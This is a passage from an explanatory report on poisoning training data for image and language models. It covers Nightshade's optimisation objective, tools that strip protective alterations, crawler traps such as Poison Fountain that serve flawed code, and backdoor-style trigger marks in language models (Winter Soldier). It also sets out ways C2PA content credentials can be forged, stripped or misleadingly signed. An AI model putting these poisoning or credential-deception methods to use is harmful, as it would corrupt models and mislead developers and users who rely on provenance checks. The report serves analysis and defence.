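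Adding clean data weakened the attack. With about 118 poisoned pictures per target, the success rate fell from 25% among 5,000 clean pictures to 1.1% among 60,000. In the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, adding clean data made little difference. Even a low success rate might be enough for a copyright owner, who could generate hundreds of pictures and might need only one good copy for a lawsuit. But a dataset of billions would presumably require far more poisoned pictures. Wang and colleagues also found that the attack failed when only six poisoned pictures reached the training set. *ME* (2025) describes a modified version that works better when few get through.

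The attack worked better on more capable versions of the generator. At the same poisoning rate, its success rate for Midjourney images rose from 18% with Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 48% with version 1.4. The researchers think this is because more capable models are better at combining several elements in one picture.

Getting the pictures into a dataset may be harder than the paper suggests. It proposes buying expired domains and changing both the images and their captions, but a published link list keeps the captions its maintainer recorded. Uploading new pictures with captions before someone compiles a dataset would avoid this problem.

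The plan is also legally uncertain. A similarity score is not a legal test, and each poisoned picture contains a piece of the original, which a court might consider a copy. If the copyright owner had released those pieces under an open licence, the developer could argue that it had permission to use them. A court might also look unfavourably on someone who caused the infringement on purpose, but the developer would first have to discover the poisoned pictures and trace them to the owner.

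## What happens when rights holders poison or mark their own work?

Artists and publishers can alter their own files so that a model learns the wrong thing from them, or so that a test can later show that a developer trained on them. These alterations worked well in their designers' experiments, but newer software can remove many of them from images, and ordinary quality filters can catch some of the marks in text. No court appears to have decided whether owners may poison their work or whether developers may clean it.

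### Why owners alter their files

Opt-outs work only if developers respect them. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that smaller AI companies have no incentive to respect them and that owners have no reliable way to detect violations. An opt-out in robots.txt also covers only the site it is on, while an alteration to a picture stays in it when someone reposts it elsewhere.

Artists can keep their work offline, but many depend on the internet to find customers. In a survey reported in *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), more than 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of these, 53% had removed or cut back their online work or expected to, and 55% of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. Copyright doesn't help much against imitation, because it protects particular pictures and not an artist's style (Research in Germany, *Light in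 the darkness*, 2025).

Rights holders can poison models in the same way strangers do, but they are entitled to edit their own pictures, can leave the captions accurate, and affect only models whose developers copied the pictures. They may also want developers to know that altered pictures exist, since poisoning can't deter copying if nobody knows about it. By contrast, someone who buys an expired domain replaces a picture that other people had chosen and checked, and needs the change to go unnoticed. Hash and signature checks don't detect a rights holder's poison, because the picture is exactly what they published.

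### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Image generators learn from features, which are lists of numbers that software computes from a picture to represent its content and style. Small changes to many pixels can change a picture's features greatly, even though the picture looks almost the same to a person. Glaze and Nightshade, both from a team at the University of Chicago, search for such changes.

Glaze protects an artist's style from imitators. An imitator can download as few as 20 of an artist's works and fine-tune a public image generator on them. In the original tests, this fine-tuning took about 18 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Glaze shifts the features of each picture towards a different style, so the imitator's model connects the artist's name with that style instead. In the same tests, 93% of surveyed artists rated the protection as successful, and 87.2% did when an artist had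 used Glaze on only a quarter of their online work.

Nightshade is meant to damage a base model that a company trains on scraped pictures. Suppose an owner wants the model to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The software takes a real picture of a dog, *x*, and a generated picture of a cat, *a*, and looks for a small change, δ, that minimises

‖*F*(*x* + δ) − *F*(*a*)‖² + α × max(‖δ‖ − *p*, 0)

*F* uses a public image generator to compute a picture's features. The first term is small when the altered dog picture has nearly the same features as the cat picture. In the second term, ‖δ‖ measures how visible the change is, and α sets the penalty for exceeding the limit *p*. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, but the model learns from it roughly as if it were a picture of a cat labelled "dog".

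The attack needs few pictures because even a huge dataset contains relatively few on any one subject. LAION-Aesthetic had 600 million captioned pictures, but Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions.

The researchers trained one model from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 pictures each. About 50 Nightshade pictures made a model draw the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and 200 did so more than 84% of the time. Attacks that only put the wrong captions on pictures needed 500 to 1,000 examples. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled the pictures a model drew for related words such as "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, the model got much worse even at subjects they hadn't targeted.

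That last experiment used 25,000 poisoned pictures, a quarter of the number of clean pictures in a standard update. The number needed also grew with the amount of clean data. In the model trained from scratch, attacking one concept took about two poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones on related subjects. The existing models had learned from an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept, so poisoning one concept while training such a model from scratch might take about 20,000 pictures.

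By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that text backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. The difference is probably because Nightshade's images have to outweigh many ordinary pictures of dogs in the training data.

Owners could still reach such numbers together. Glaze and Nightshade had more than 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, according to Research in Germany. But a download doesn't show that someone altered and published pictures, and nobody seems to have shown that either tool made a commercial image generator worse.

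### Removing the alterations

Anyone can download these tools, including people who want to defeat them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used them to alter pictures and trained a program called LightShed on the results. In their tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It could also remove the alterations, and it worked against Glaze too.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how software can detect and remove protective alterations from a picture. A neural network estimates the alteration separately from the picture's content. The software then calculates the estimate's entropy, roughly how much information it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software treats the picture as altered and subtracts the estimate from it. This works because the alterations have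 regular patterns that the network can learn.

Shan and colleagues argued that even a perfect detector would help artists, because a developer who threw out every Nightshade picture would be doing what the artists wanted. LightShed weakens this argument because it lets a developer clean the pictures and train on them anyway. Hanna Foerster, its lead author, warned in a University of Cambridge news item that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used without consent.

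By 2026, removing such alterations no longer required a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with a short instruction such as "Denoise the image". This weakened or removed all six kinds of protection they tested, including Mist, which protects against style imitation much as Glaze does.

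In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a generator on Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh. A classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the generated pictures. The figure rose to 74.6% after the image model FLUX cleaned the paintings, compared with 48.2% for an earlier specialised method. With FLUX, Van Gogh was still the classifier's first guess for only 4.1% of the pictures.

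In a second experiment with pictures of cats, LightShed did not effectively remove Mist's protection. People preferred the results after cleaning with OpenAI's GPT-4o to those after LightShed, though only six participants compared them. Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade, so LightShed remains the more direct evidence against those two.

They also tried to strengthen a tool that protects photographs of faces by including the cleaning step in its design, but the cleaning still defeated 83% of the new alterations. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that its cleaning method neutralised two tools designed to prevent style imitation, including Mist.

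An artist has to choose a protective alteration before posting a picture, but an imitator can keep a copy and try to remove the alteration with every cleaning tool that comes out later. Cleaning is a bigger problem for Glaze than for Nightshade because an imitator has to clean only about 20 pictures, while a developer may have to check billions. Tests that leave out cleaning can therefore make a tool look safer than it is. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026), which predicts how well different artworks resist imitation, leaves cleaning out of its main experiments and tests it separately.

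### Traps for crawlers

Website owners can also use decoy pages without altering their real work. Most decoy tools are designed to waste a crawler's time and money, and only some are designed to damage a model.

| Tool | What the crawler receives | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Labyrinth | Linked, AI-written pages based on real science | Waste resources and identify bots |
| Nepenthes | Endless linked pages of incoherent text, sent slowly | Waste resources |
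| Iocaine | Word strings, titles and links, with no article | Waste resources |
| Poison Fountain | Code and technical text with hidden errors | Damage models |

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes an optional service for its customers. When a bot seems to be ignoring a site's no-crawl rules, Cloudflare adds hidden links to the pages the bot receives. These links lead to a maze of decoy pages. Cloudflare reasons that no human would follow four such links in a row, so it can add any visitor that does to its list of known bots. Cloudflare uses accurate text in the decoys to avoid spreading misinformation, so a model trained on them would mostly learn true but irrelevant facts.

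Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, programs that keep a crawler busy with worthless pages. Nepenthes uses a Markov generator, which picks each word according to what usually follows the words before it. Short passages of the output look plausible, but the full text makes no sense. The quality filters that many developers use would probably discard most of this text, so a tarpit may cost the crawler's owner money without affecting the model.

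Poison Fountain started in January 2026 to sabotage AI models. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies. Participating websites pass crawlers' requests to a central feed, which creates new faulty material each time. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues describe this material as resembling technical documentation and source code, but with errors in what it states or does.

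It is hard to find out how much of this material developers collect. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store. Nobody seems to have shown that AI Labyrinth, a tarpit or Poison Fountain has changed a commercial model.

One well-known success for activists involved live search. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search results falsely stated that President Trump and Vice President Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes this partly to members of a Reddit forum who were planting the story about Vance. The story could reach the search results without being in any model's training data.

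Owners can try to limit decoys to crawlers that ignore opt-outs. AI Labyrinth lets verified crawlers browse normally. The forum plugin *Discourse Poison Fountain* disallows its poisoned pages in robots.txt by default, so a crawler that obeys the file never fetches them. The central Poison Fountain feed lacks this protection because it returns generated material even when a crawler requests robots.txt.

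### Marks that prove use

Mapmakers used to add a made-up street or town to their maps so they could tell if a rival had copied their work. The hobbyist with the map of US states could do the same, but a language model trained on the map might never output the fake town's name. Researchers therefore look for statistical traces of marked data in a model's predictions.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted unique computer-written passages into public-domain books. They had the books included in the 3-trillion-token training dataset of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, then tested whether the model predicted these passages better than similar ones left out of the training data. With 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times in a book, the best test had an AUC of 0.748, meaning it would rank an inserted passage above an unused one about 75%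 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests could not detect passages repeated 100 times.

A thousand copies of a 100-token passage come to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. Deduplication like Olmo 3's would probably remove most of the copies. A 75% success rate is also weak evidence about a single book, though a publisher could combine results from many books.

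*Data Taggants* by Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) describes a mark for labelled image datasets that has a known false-positive rate. The dataset's owner creates ten secret keys, which stay out of the dataset. Each key is a picture of random noise paired with a label chosen at random from 1,000 categories. The owner then slightly alters 0.1% of the pictures in the dataset so that a model trained on the dataset will tend to give the keys their secret labels.

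To test a suspect model, the owner shows it the keys and counts how many secret labels appear among its ten most likely answers. A model that never trained on the dataset can match a label only by luck, because the owner chose the labels at random. The chance is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, for each key. The chance of matching at least *m* of the ten keys is therefore

Σᵢ₌ₘ¹⁰ C(10, *i*) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ⁱ

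Here C(10, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the ten keys. For three matches, the result is about 0.011%. An owner who accused only developers whose models matched at least three keys would accuse about one innocent developer in 8,800.

When the owner and the developer used the same type of model and training method, the trained models matched 87.5% of the keys on average. When both differed, the average was often about one key in ten. A model that wasn't trained on the marked dataset has nearly a 10% chance of matching at least one key. The researchers didn't test cases where a developer mixes the marked dataset into a larger one.

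*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. Its secret key is a sequence of random tokens followed by a secret response, and neither appears in the training data. The key works like a backdoor's trigger, but the response is harmless. With less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, a test of a 1.4-billion-parameter model gave a p-value of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. This is the chance that a model never trained on the marked data would match the secret responses at least as well.

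Such a mark would be easy to remove in practice. The poisoned passages were visibly garbled, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. The owner also needs to know how the developer's software splits text into tokens, and to have enough computing power to design the passages with their own model.

Even a tiny p-value doesn't show how the developer obtained the data. A licensed copy, a pirated copy and a repost on another site would all leave the same mark. The owner should also record the keys before publishing the data, for example by giving a hash of them to an independent party. Otherwise a dishonest owner could try many keys on a finished model and present only those that matched.

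### Is it legal to poison your own work?

No court has ruled on the subject, so both sides have to argue from laws written for other purposes. Owners can argue that they may edit their own pictures and have no general duty to publish files suitable for AI training. A developer who copies a picture without permission, or after an opt-out, is also in a poor position to complain about its quality. Developers can respond that the right to edit a file doesn't include a right to cause damage with it. Nightshade's creators say openly that it corrupts a model for all users, which would help a developer show intent.

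A developer might rely on computer-misuse law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers knowingly transmitting information and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data. An owner could reply that they never entered the developer's systems, and that the developer chose to fetch the picture and train on it. The developer would also have to prove that this owner's files damaged the model, which would be hard when the dataset contains billions of others.

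The owner's defence is weaker if a server sends poison only to identified crawlers, because that looks more like a deliberate transmission to a chosen target. Poison Fountain's participants could also find it harder to argue self-defence, since the project aims to harm AI systems in general and its faulty code isn't a copy of anyone's protected work.

Contracts could count against either side. A site's terms may forbid scraping, though it is disputed whether they bind a crawler operator who never agreed to them. An artist may also have accepted a platform's rules against harmful uploads, or sold pictures to a developer specifically for training. Giving that developer pictures altered with Nightshade would probably break the contract, so an owner who sells licences should keep unaltered copies for paying customers.

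Owners may also argue that Glaze is a technical protection measure, which the law forbids others to bypass. EU copyright law protects effective measures against unauthorised uses, including "transformation of the work". A developer could answer that anyone can still view and copy a picture treated with Glaze, which only spoils what a model learns from it, and that copyright doesn't protect style. The success of cleaning tools doesn't settle whether Glaze counts as effective, because laws against bypassing protection would be unnecessary if nobody could do it.

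American law also distinguishes measures that control access to a work from measures that only restrict copying. It forbids people to bypass access controls. For copying restrictions, it forbids supplying tools to bypass them but not bypassing them. So even if a court treated Glaze as a copying restriction, the law might apply to someone who distributes a tool like LightShed but not to a developer who privately removes Glaze from pictures. No court appears to have decided whether Glaze or Nightshade falls into either category.

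Poison can also harm people who had a right to use the work, because a Nightshade picture is the same whoever downloads it, whether a researcher with permission or a company that ignored an opt-out. EU law lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Owners may protect the security of their networks and databases during this mining, but only as far as necessary, so a researcher could argue that poisoning the pictures goes too far. Writing for Techdirt in June 2026, Tori Noble pointed out that journalists, watchdog groups and the Internet Archive also depend on automated access to the web.

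## What do C2PA Content Credentials prove about training data?

A valid Content Credential shows that a particular program or device signed a file, and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature covers. It doesn't show that the content is honest, so a poisoned picture can carry a valid credential. Most pictures have no credential. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey by the organisation that sets metadata standards for news photographs, found credentials on 0.54% of the images it sampled from news sites in November 2026. Developers can use credentials mainly to confirm that a file or dataset is the same one a trusted source released.

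### How a program signs a file

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the standard behind these credentials. Its participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose the hobbyist draws the map of US states in a program that supports the standard. When the hobbyist exports the map, the program follows these steps from C2PA's specification:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might record when the program created the map, and another might contain a thumbnail.
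2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file and stores the hash in a further assertion.
3. It lists all the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of the key. It can also get a timestamp from an independent service.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and usually embeds this in the file. "Content Credential" is the non-technical name for a manifest.

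In symbols, with H for the hash function and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the assertions:

*h* = H(file without any excluded parts)

claim = {H(*a*₁), …, H(*a*ₙ)}, where one assertion contains *h*

signature = Sign(claim, secret key)

If someone moves a border on the map, the file no longer matches *h*. If they put a new *h* in the assertion, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they then correct the claim, the claim no longer matches the signature. They can't produce a new signature from the drawing program without its key, but they can delete the whole credential or replace it with one from a different program.

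When a program builds a file from other files, it can list them as ingredients. If the hobbyist pastes in a coastline from another signed map, the new credential can refer to that map's credential, so a reader can trace the history through both. Each later edit can add another manifest. An editor may remove some earlier assertions, for instance to hide a location, but can't alter them.

C2PA's security guidance distinguishes three results from a validator, the software that checks a credential. A file is well-formed if the validator can read it without errors. It is valid if the hashes and signature match and the certificate has not expired or been revoked. It is trusted if the certificate also traces back to a recognised authority. Anyone can make their own certificate, so a file can be valid without being trusted.

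C2PA keeps a list of approved certificate authorities. Since version 2.0 of the standard, published in January 2024, certificates from these authorities have identified hardware and software instead of people. The signature on the hobbyist's map therefore comes from the drawing program, not the hobbyist. A person who wants to prove their own identity can add a separate, optional statement, as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* explains.

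The word "authentic" can cause confusion. C2PA's specification uses "authenticity" for facts about a file that software can check for tampering. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that content truthfully represents real events, and stresses that C2PA doesn't prove this. C2PA's own principles state that its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad.

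### Hard and soft bindings

A credential contains a cryptographic hash of the content, called a hard binding. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) points out that changing a single bit of the content detaches the credential from it. A website that compresses the hobbyist's map therefore breaks the binding.

A soft binding survives such changes. It is either an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks, much like a perceptual hash. Someone who finds a copy of the map without its credential can use either one to look up the credential in an online repository.

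This is less useful against poisoning, for the same reason a perceptual hash is. A copy of the map with a backdoor patch in one corner could still lead to the original's credential. The hard binding would then fail, but it would also fail for a harmlessly compressed copy. The developer would know where the picture probably came from, but not whether someone had tampered with it.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, also describes fingerprints as too unreliable for high-confidence checks. It describes a more promising method, which uses a watermark to recover a credential signed by a secure online service. Even so, it warns that the most capable attackers, such as those working for governments, are likely to be able to defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints.

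### Signing a dataset

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same method to training data. If a dataset is a single file, the maintainer can protect it with one credential that contains its hash. If it has many files, the maintainer can sign a top-level credential that lists each file as an ingredient, and pictures in the dataset can keep their own credentials. For large collections, the guidance recommends a plain list of each file's address and hash. If the files can't hold a credential, the maintainer can store it in a separate "sidecar" file.

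The guidance also suggests separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset. An attacker could poison a model by moving examples between these parts or changing the order in which the model processes them. A fine-tuned model's credential can list the base model and the fine-tuning data as ingredients.

According to the guidance, a user can check the dataset's hash to confirm that no data poisoning attack has modified it. Like the unsigned hashes in some link-list datasets, this check detects only changes made after the maintainer computed the hash, so it would miss poison already in the dataset. The signature adds evidence of who published the dataset. C2PA's security guidance is more careful and describes checking the provenance of training data as one step in a larger process.

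The maintainer also has to include the hashes. Version 2.3 of the specification added an assertion that can point to outside material by web address, without a hash. Validators don't fetch outside assertion data during the normal check. If a maintainer referred to training files this way, the files could change after signing while the credential stayed valid, which would allow split-view poisoning again.

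### Text and permission to train

C2PA published version 2.4, the newest that Golaszewski and colleagues discuss, in April 2026. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added support for plain text documents, according to C2PA's announcement. The credential is embedded in the text as invisible characters. Earlier versions supported text only in formats such as PDF and Office documents. C2PA's AI guidance predates the change and still recommends sidecar files for text datasets.

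Preparing web text for training would probably destroy most text credentials. Olmo 3's developers, for example, stripped out page code and removed repeated passages, and either step can change the text that a credential's hash covers. To use the credentials, a developer would need to check each document before cleaning it and keep a separate record of the result. Few publishers are likely to have signed their older pages, so these checks would help mainly with new text.

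C2PA removed its own assertion about AI training in version 2.0. The Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains a replacement, the training-and-data-mining assertion. According to C2PA's AI guidance, a signer can use it to allow, restrict or forbid the use of a file for generative models, other models or both. The guidance suggests that AI companies could also attach it to their models and outputs to tell others not to train on them.

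Unlike robots.txt, this assertion is part of the file, so it can stay with a photograph that someone reposts on another site. But a valid signature doesn't show that the signer owned the photograph. Someone could sign another person's photograph in an ordinary editing program and allow training on it, which would be licence laundering with a valid credential.

Photographs can also carry unsigned preferences about data mining. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that these preferences appeared in the *Chicago Tribune*'s pictures in September 2026, along with captions and credits that had been missing. Anyone who edits the file can change an unsigned preference without leaving a trace.

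### Four ways to mislead a developer

The hobbyist's signed map shows what a validator can detect. In each case below, the developer downloads the picture and runs the standard check.

| What happened | Result of the check | Does it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker bought the expired domain and attached the old credential to a new picture | The hash doesn't match | Yes |
| An attacker bought the expired domain and posted an unsigned picture | No credential | Only if the developer expected one |
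| A website removed the credential from the real map | No credential | Only if the developer expected one |
| An attacker signed a false map with an approved program | Valid and trusted | No |
| Someone paired the real map with a false caption | Valid and trusted | No |

An attacker who swaps the file has no reason to reuse the old credential. It is easier to post an unsigned picture, and almost every other picture on the web is unsigned too. The developer could detect the swap if the dataset's maintainer had recorded that the original was signed. But a maintainer who records that much could instead publish a hash of the original, which would let the developer detect the swap even if the original had no credential.

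A stripped credential leaves a picture without evidence of its origin, but its absence reveals little about the picture itself. C2PA's security guidance acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. A developer who rejected pictures without credentials would lose sound ones like the map, but accepting them would also let in unsigned pictures from attackers. If the drawing program had added a watermark, the developer might be able to use it to look up the missing credential.

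An attacker can sign a false map without stealing a key or deceiving a certificate authority. Approved certificates identify software, so the attacker can use the same drawing program as a hobbyist and get the same kind of signature. If the model developer later discovers the poison, rejecting every file signed by that program would also remove honest users' work. An identity assertion would let the developer reject files more selectively, but an attacker can leave it out.

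In January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners published an information sheet on Content Credentials. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026), the agencies acknowledged that credentials strengthen attribution but depend on wide adoption, and that legitimate signers can still sign misleading statements.

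In a dataset that lists links to pictures, a picture's signature doesn't cover its caption, because the caption is in the list and not in the picture file. The dataset's maintainer could sign each picture and caption together, which would reveal later changes but not captions that were already false. Even a caption inside the picture file may not be covered, because since version 2.2, C2PA's main hashing method has let signers exclude a file's traditional metadata, where photographers often store captions.

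### Flaws in the system itself

The cases above assume that the cryptography and the software work as intended. Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, tested this assumption by studying version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products. They concluded that the system meets neither of C2PA's two security claims, which are that validators can detect changes to a credential and that they can detect changes to the protected parts of a file.

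Validators don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated picture, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another certified validator reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. A developer who relied on Adobe's result could have accepted the AI picture as a signed photograph.

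C2PA made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, in order to protect privacy. The only method it permits is to ask an online service about the certificate, which could reveal what someone is looking at. C2PA forbids the alternative, a downloadable list of revoked certificates, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists protect privacy better. A developer checking millions of files needs this privacy less than a person reading the news does, and could require a revocation check before accepting a file.

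A picture's timestamp can also be replaced, because the independent service puts it on the signature and nothing in the signed data refers back to it. When the researchers replaced one, validators displayed the new date without a warning. This matters for training data because a developer might use the date to work out whether a picture is older than an attack or an opt-out.

The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had stored the location in an excluded part of the file, so a certified validator accepted the photograph and displayed the false location. C2PA allows these exclusions partly so that people can remove private details later. The researchers would prefer to protect the whole file and have whoever removes a detail sign the change.

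Some files eventually fail Content Credentials validation even though they haven't changed. For example, a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but not a year later. Under C2PA's specification, credentials can remain verifiable indefinitely if they have trusted timestamps. A dataset can stay in use for years, so a developer should record the validation result when a file arrives rather than rely on repeating the check later.

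Golaszewski and colleagues report that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. One of their complaints was that validators disagreed because credentials lacked a version number. Version 2.3 lets signing software state which version it follows but doesn't require it. Version 2.3 also extended exclusions to a second hashing method, which gives signers more ways to leave parts of a file unprotected.

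The two 2026 audits judge the conformance programme differently. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 and found that certification relied mostly on what companies reported about their own products, without a review of the source code. Young and colleagues are more positive, writing that since version 2.3 the programme has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates, so validators can distinguish a well-protected signer from a weak one. They add that C2PA must ensure the certificates reflect the security a product really offers, and they call for regular attacks on the system to find its flaws.

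### Cameras and AI-made pictures

Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline cameras can't provide high-confidence provenance, because an attacker can tamper with the device. C2PA's security guidance describes an attacker feeding a fake picture to a camera's processor in place of the signal from the lens. Young and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of the hardware that isolate the signing process from the rest of the device.

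InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs pixel data at the sensor. Apple's cloud service then develops the photograph and signs the result, outside C2PA's system of trust. Critics quickly pointed out that someone could photograph a screen. The sensor would correctly sign the pixel data even if the screen showed a map with false borders.

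AI-generated pictures can also carry credentials that don't mention AI. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion XL and gave each an invisible watermark marking it as AI-made. They then attached credentials that described the pictures only as edited in a photo program. The credential and the watermark contradicted each other, but both passed verification because the two are checked separately.

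They propose running both checks and comparing the results. This method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including those the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. A developer could use it only for watermarks it can read, and Young and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to their detectors. The method also wouldn't help with poisoned images made without AI.

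Nemecek and colleagues say that C2PA's rules allow this deception because the signer only has to leave out one field, the source type. But their example also replaces the action "created" with "edited" and names a different program. Since version 2.1, the specification has required every standard credential to record that the program either created or opened the file, and C2PA's implementation guidance requires a source type for new content. A credential with only an "edited" action therefore doesn't seem to follow the current rules.

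An attacker might still open an AI-generated picture in an approved editor and save it as an edited file. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers made their own certificate. A validator that used C2PA's list would have reported the credentials as valid but not trusted. In July 2026 C2PA published *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content*, which gives developers non-binding guidance on marking both kinds of content.

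Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media appear synthetic and synthetic media appear real. Many developers might want to keep AI-generated pictures out of their training data, and credentials could help. But after a reversal attack, a filter that relied on credentials would discard genuine photographs and keep disguised AI pictures.

### How many files carry credentials

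More cameras and phones can now sign pictures. Leica released the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that the Google Pixel 10 and a professional Sony video camera now have it too. AI companies have adopted the technology unevenly. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used labelling standards like C2PA.

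Very few of these credentials reach the public web. IPTC's November 2026 survey found them on 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40, from 477 news sites in 122 countries. That was more than in July, when IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) counted 15 among 6,845 images. Thirteen of those 15 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one was on a picture that someone had changed after signing, probably by compressing it. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website.

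The survey may not represent the wider web. IPTC checks only the lead image from up to 20 recent articles per site, and lead images are more likely than smaller ones to keep their metadata. It also leaves out sites that block its crawler. There seem to be no comparable figures for whole training datasets, or for text.

IPTC can't tell from a finished web page whether the publisher removed a credential or the photographer never added one. But removal is common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip credentials. Cloudflare, which resizes images for many websites, keeps them only if the site owner turns on a setting, according to its *Preserve Content Credentials*. Ordinary metadata is disappearing too. IPTC found none embedded in 89.3% of news images in September 2026, compared with 80% in a similar 2018 survey.

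Metadata that survives is useful only to software that reads it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study in which Instagram recognised some pictures as made by Meta's AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had used an IPTC label instead of a C2PA credential, and the other platforms apparently didn't check for that label.

No large developer seems to have published a training pipeline that reads Content Credentials. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model that can process images, describes unusually strict provenance rules, which rely on licences and robots.txt. The developers exclude non-commercial and paywalled material, and if a site opts out, they also drop older copies of its pages. But they say they can't apply a site's opt-out to image datasets that record only the address of a hosting service, because the host may not own the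 picture. A credential that states a training preference might help there.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) showed that developers can look for ownership information in image files by searching web-scraped training data for copyright notices, watermarks and completed copyright fields in image metadata. A similar search for Content Credentials would have to happen before the developer resizes the images, because resizing breaks the hard binding.

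California law may increase the number of credentials. Young and colleagues explain that from January 2027 the state will require large platforms to keep certain provenance data where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices sold there will have to let users add such data. More pictures would then have a recorded origin, but nobody would have to check whether what they show is true.

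### Training only on signed data

A developer that accepted only signed pictures would have rejected more than 99% of the images in IPTC's November survey. It would probably reject an even larger share of text, because embedding credentials in plain text became possible only in December 2025. The Common Crawl pages that make up three-quarters of Olmo 3's training mix date from before then. Someone could sign an old file now, but the signature would show only what the file contained on the day of signing.

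The rule would also change the mix of images that rem
ain. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 credentialed images in IPTC's July survey, more than any other signer, and it uses credentials to label AI-generated content. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a developer seeking trustworthy photographs could collect a large share of AI-generated pictures. The rule would exclude most photographs from older cameras and most images from websites that compress them.

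Attackers would adapt to the rule more easily than honest publishers. Suppose the 200 accurate pages and 10 false ones in the earlier example are maps. At the rate in IPTC's survey, about one of the accurate maps would have a credential. If the attacker signed all 10 false maps, only 11 maps would remain, and the false share would rise from 4.8% to 91%. This is an extreme version of the problem with filtering by licence.

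A developer could narrow the rule to accept only files that certain publishers have signed and agreed to supply. The credential would then confirm that a news agency's photograph had arrived unchanged, and the developer would rely on the agency's reputation to trust its content. This requires a certificate or identity assertion that names the agency, because anyone who bought the same editing software could produce a file with that software's signature.

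## Can a developer detect or trace poisoned data?

A developer can often detect crude poison, and can prove that nobody has changed a dataset since a certain date. Poison that looks like ordinary text and was in the dataset from the start is much harder to find. In experiments from 2026, it got past filters that had been given a full description of the attack. Checks during and after training cover other parts of the problem, but each one depends on something it can't test.

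| Stage | Check | What it can find | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Filters that read the data | Examples that look unusual | That poison looks different from clean data |
| Before training | Hashes and signed records | Changes made after the first record | Whoever made the first record |
| During training | Repeating some of the training | Data the developer didn't declare | The declared data |
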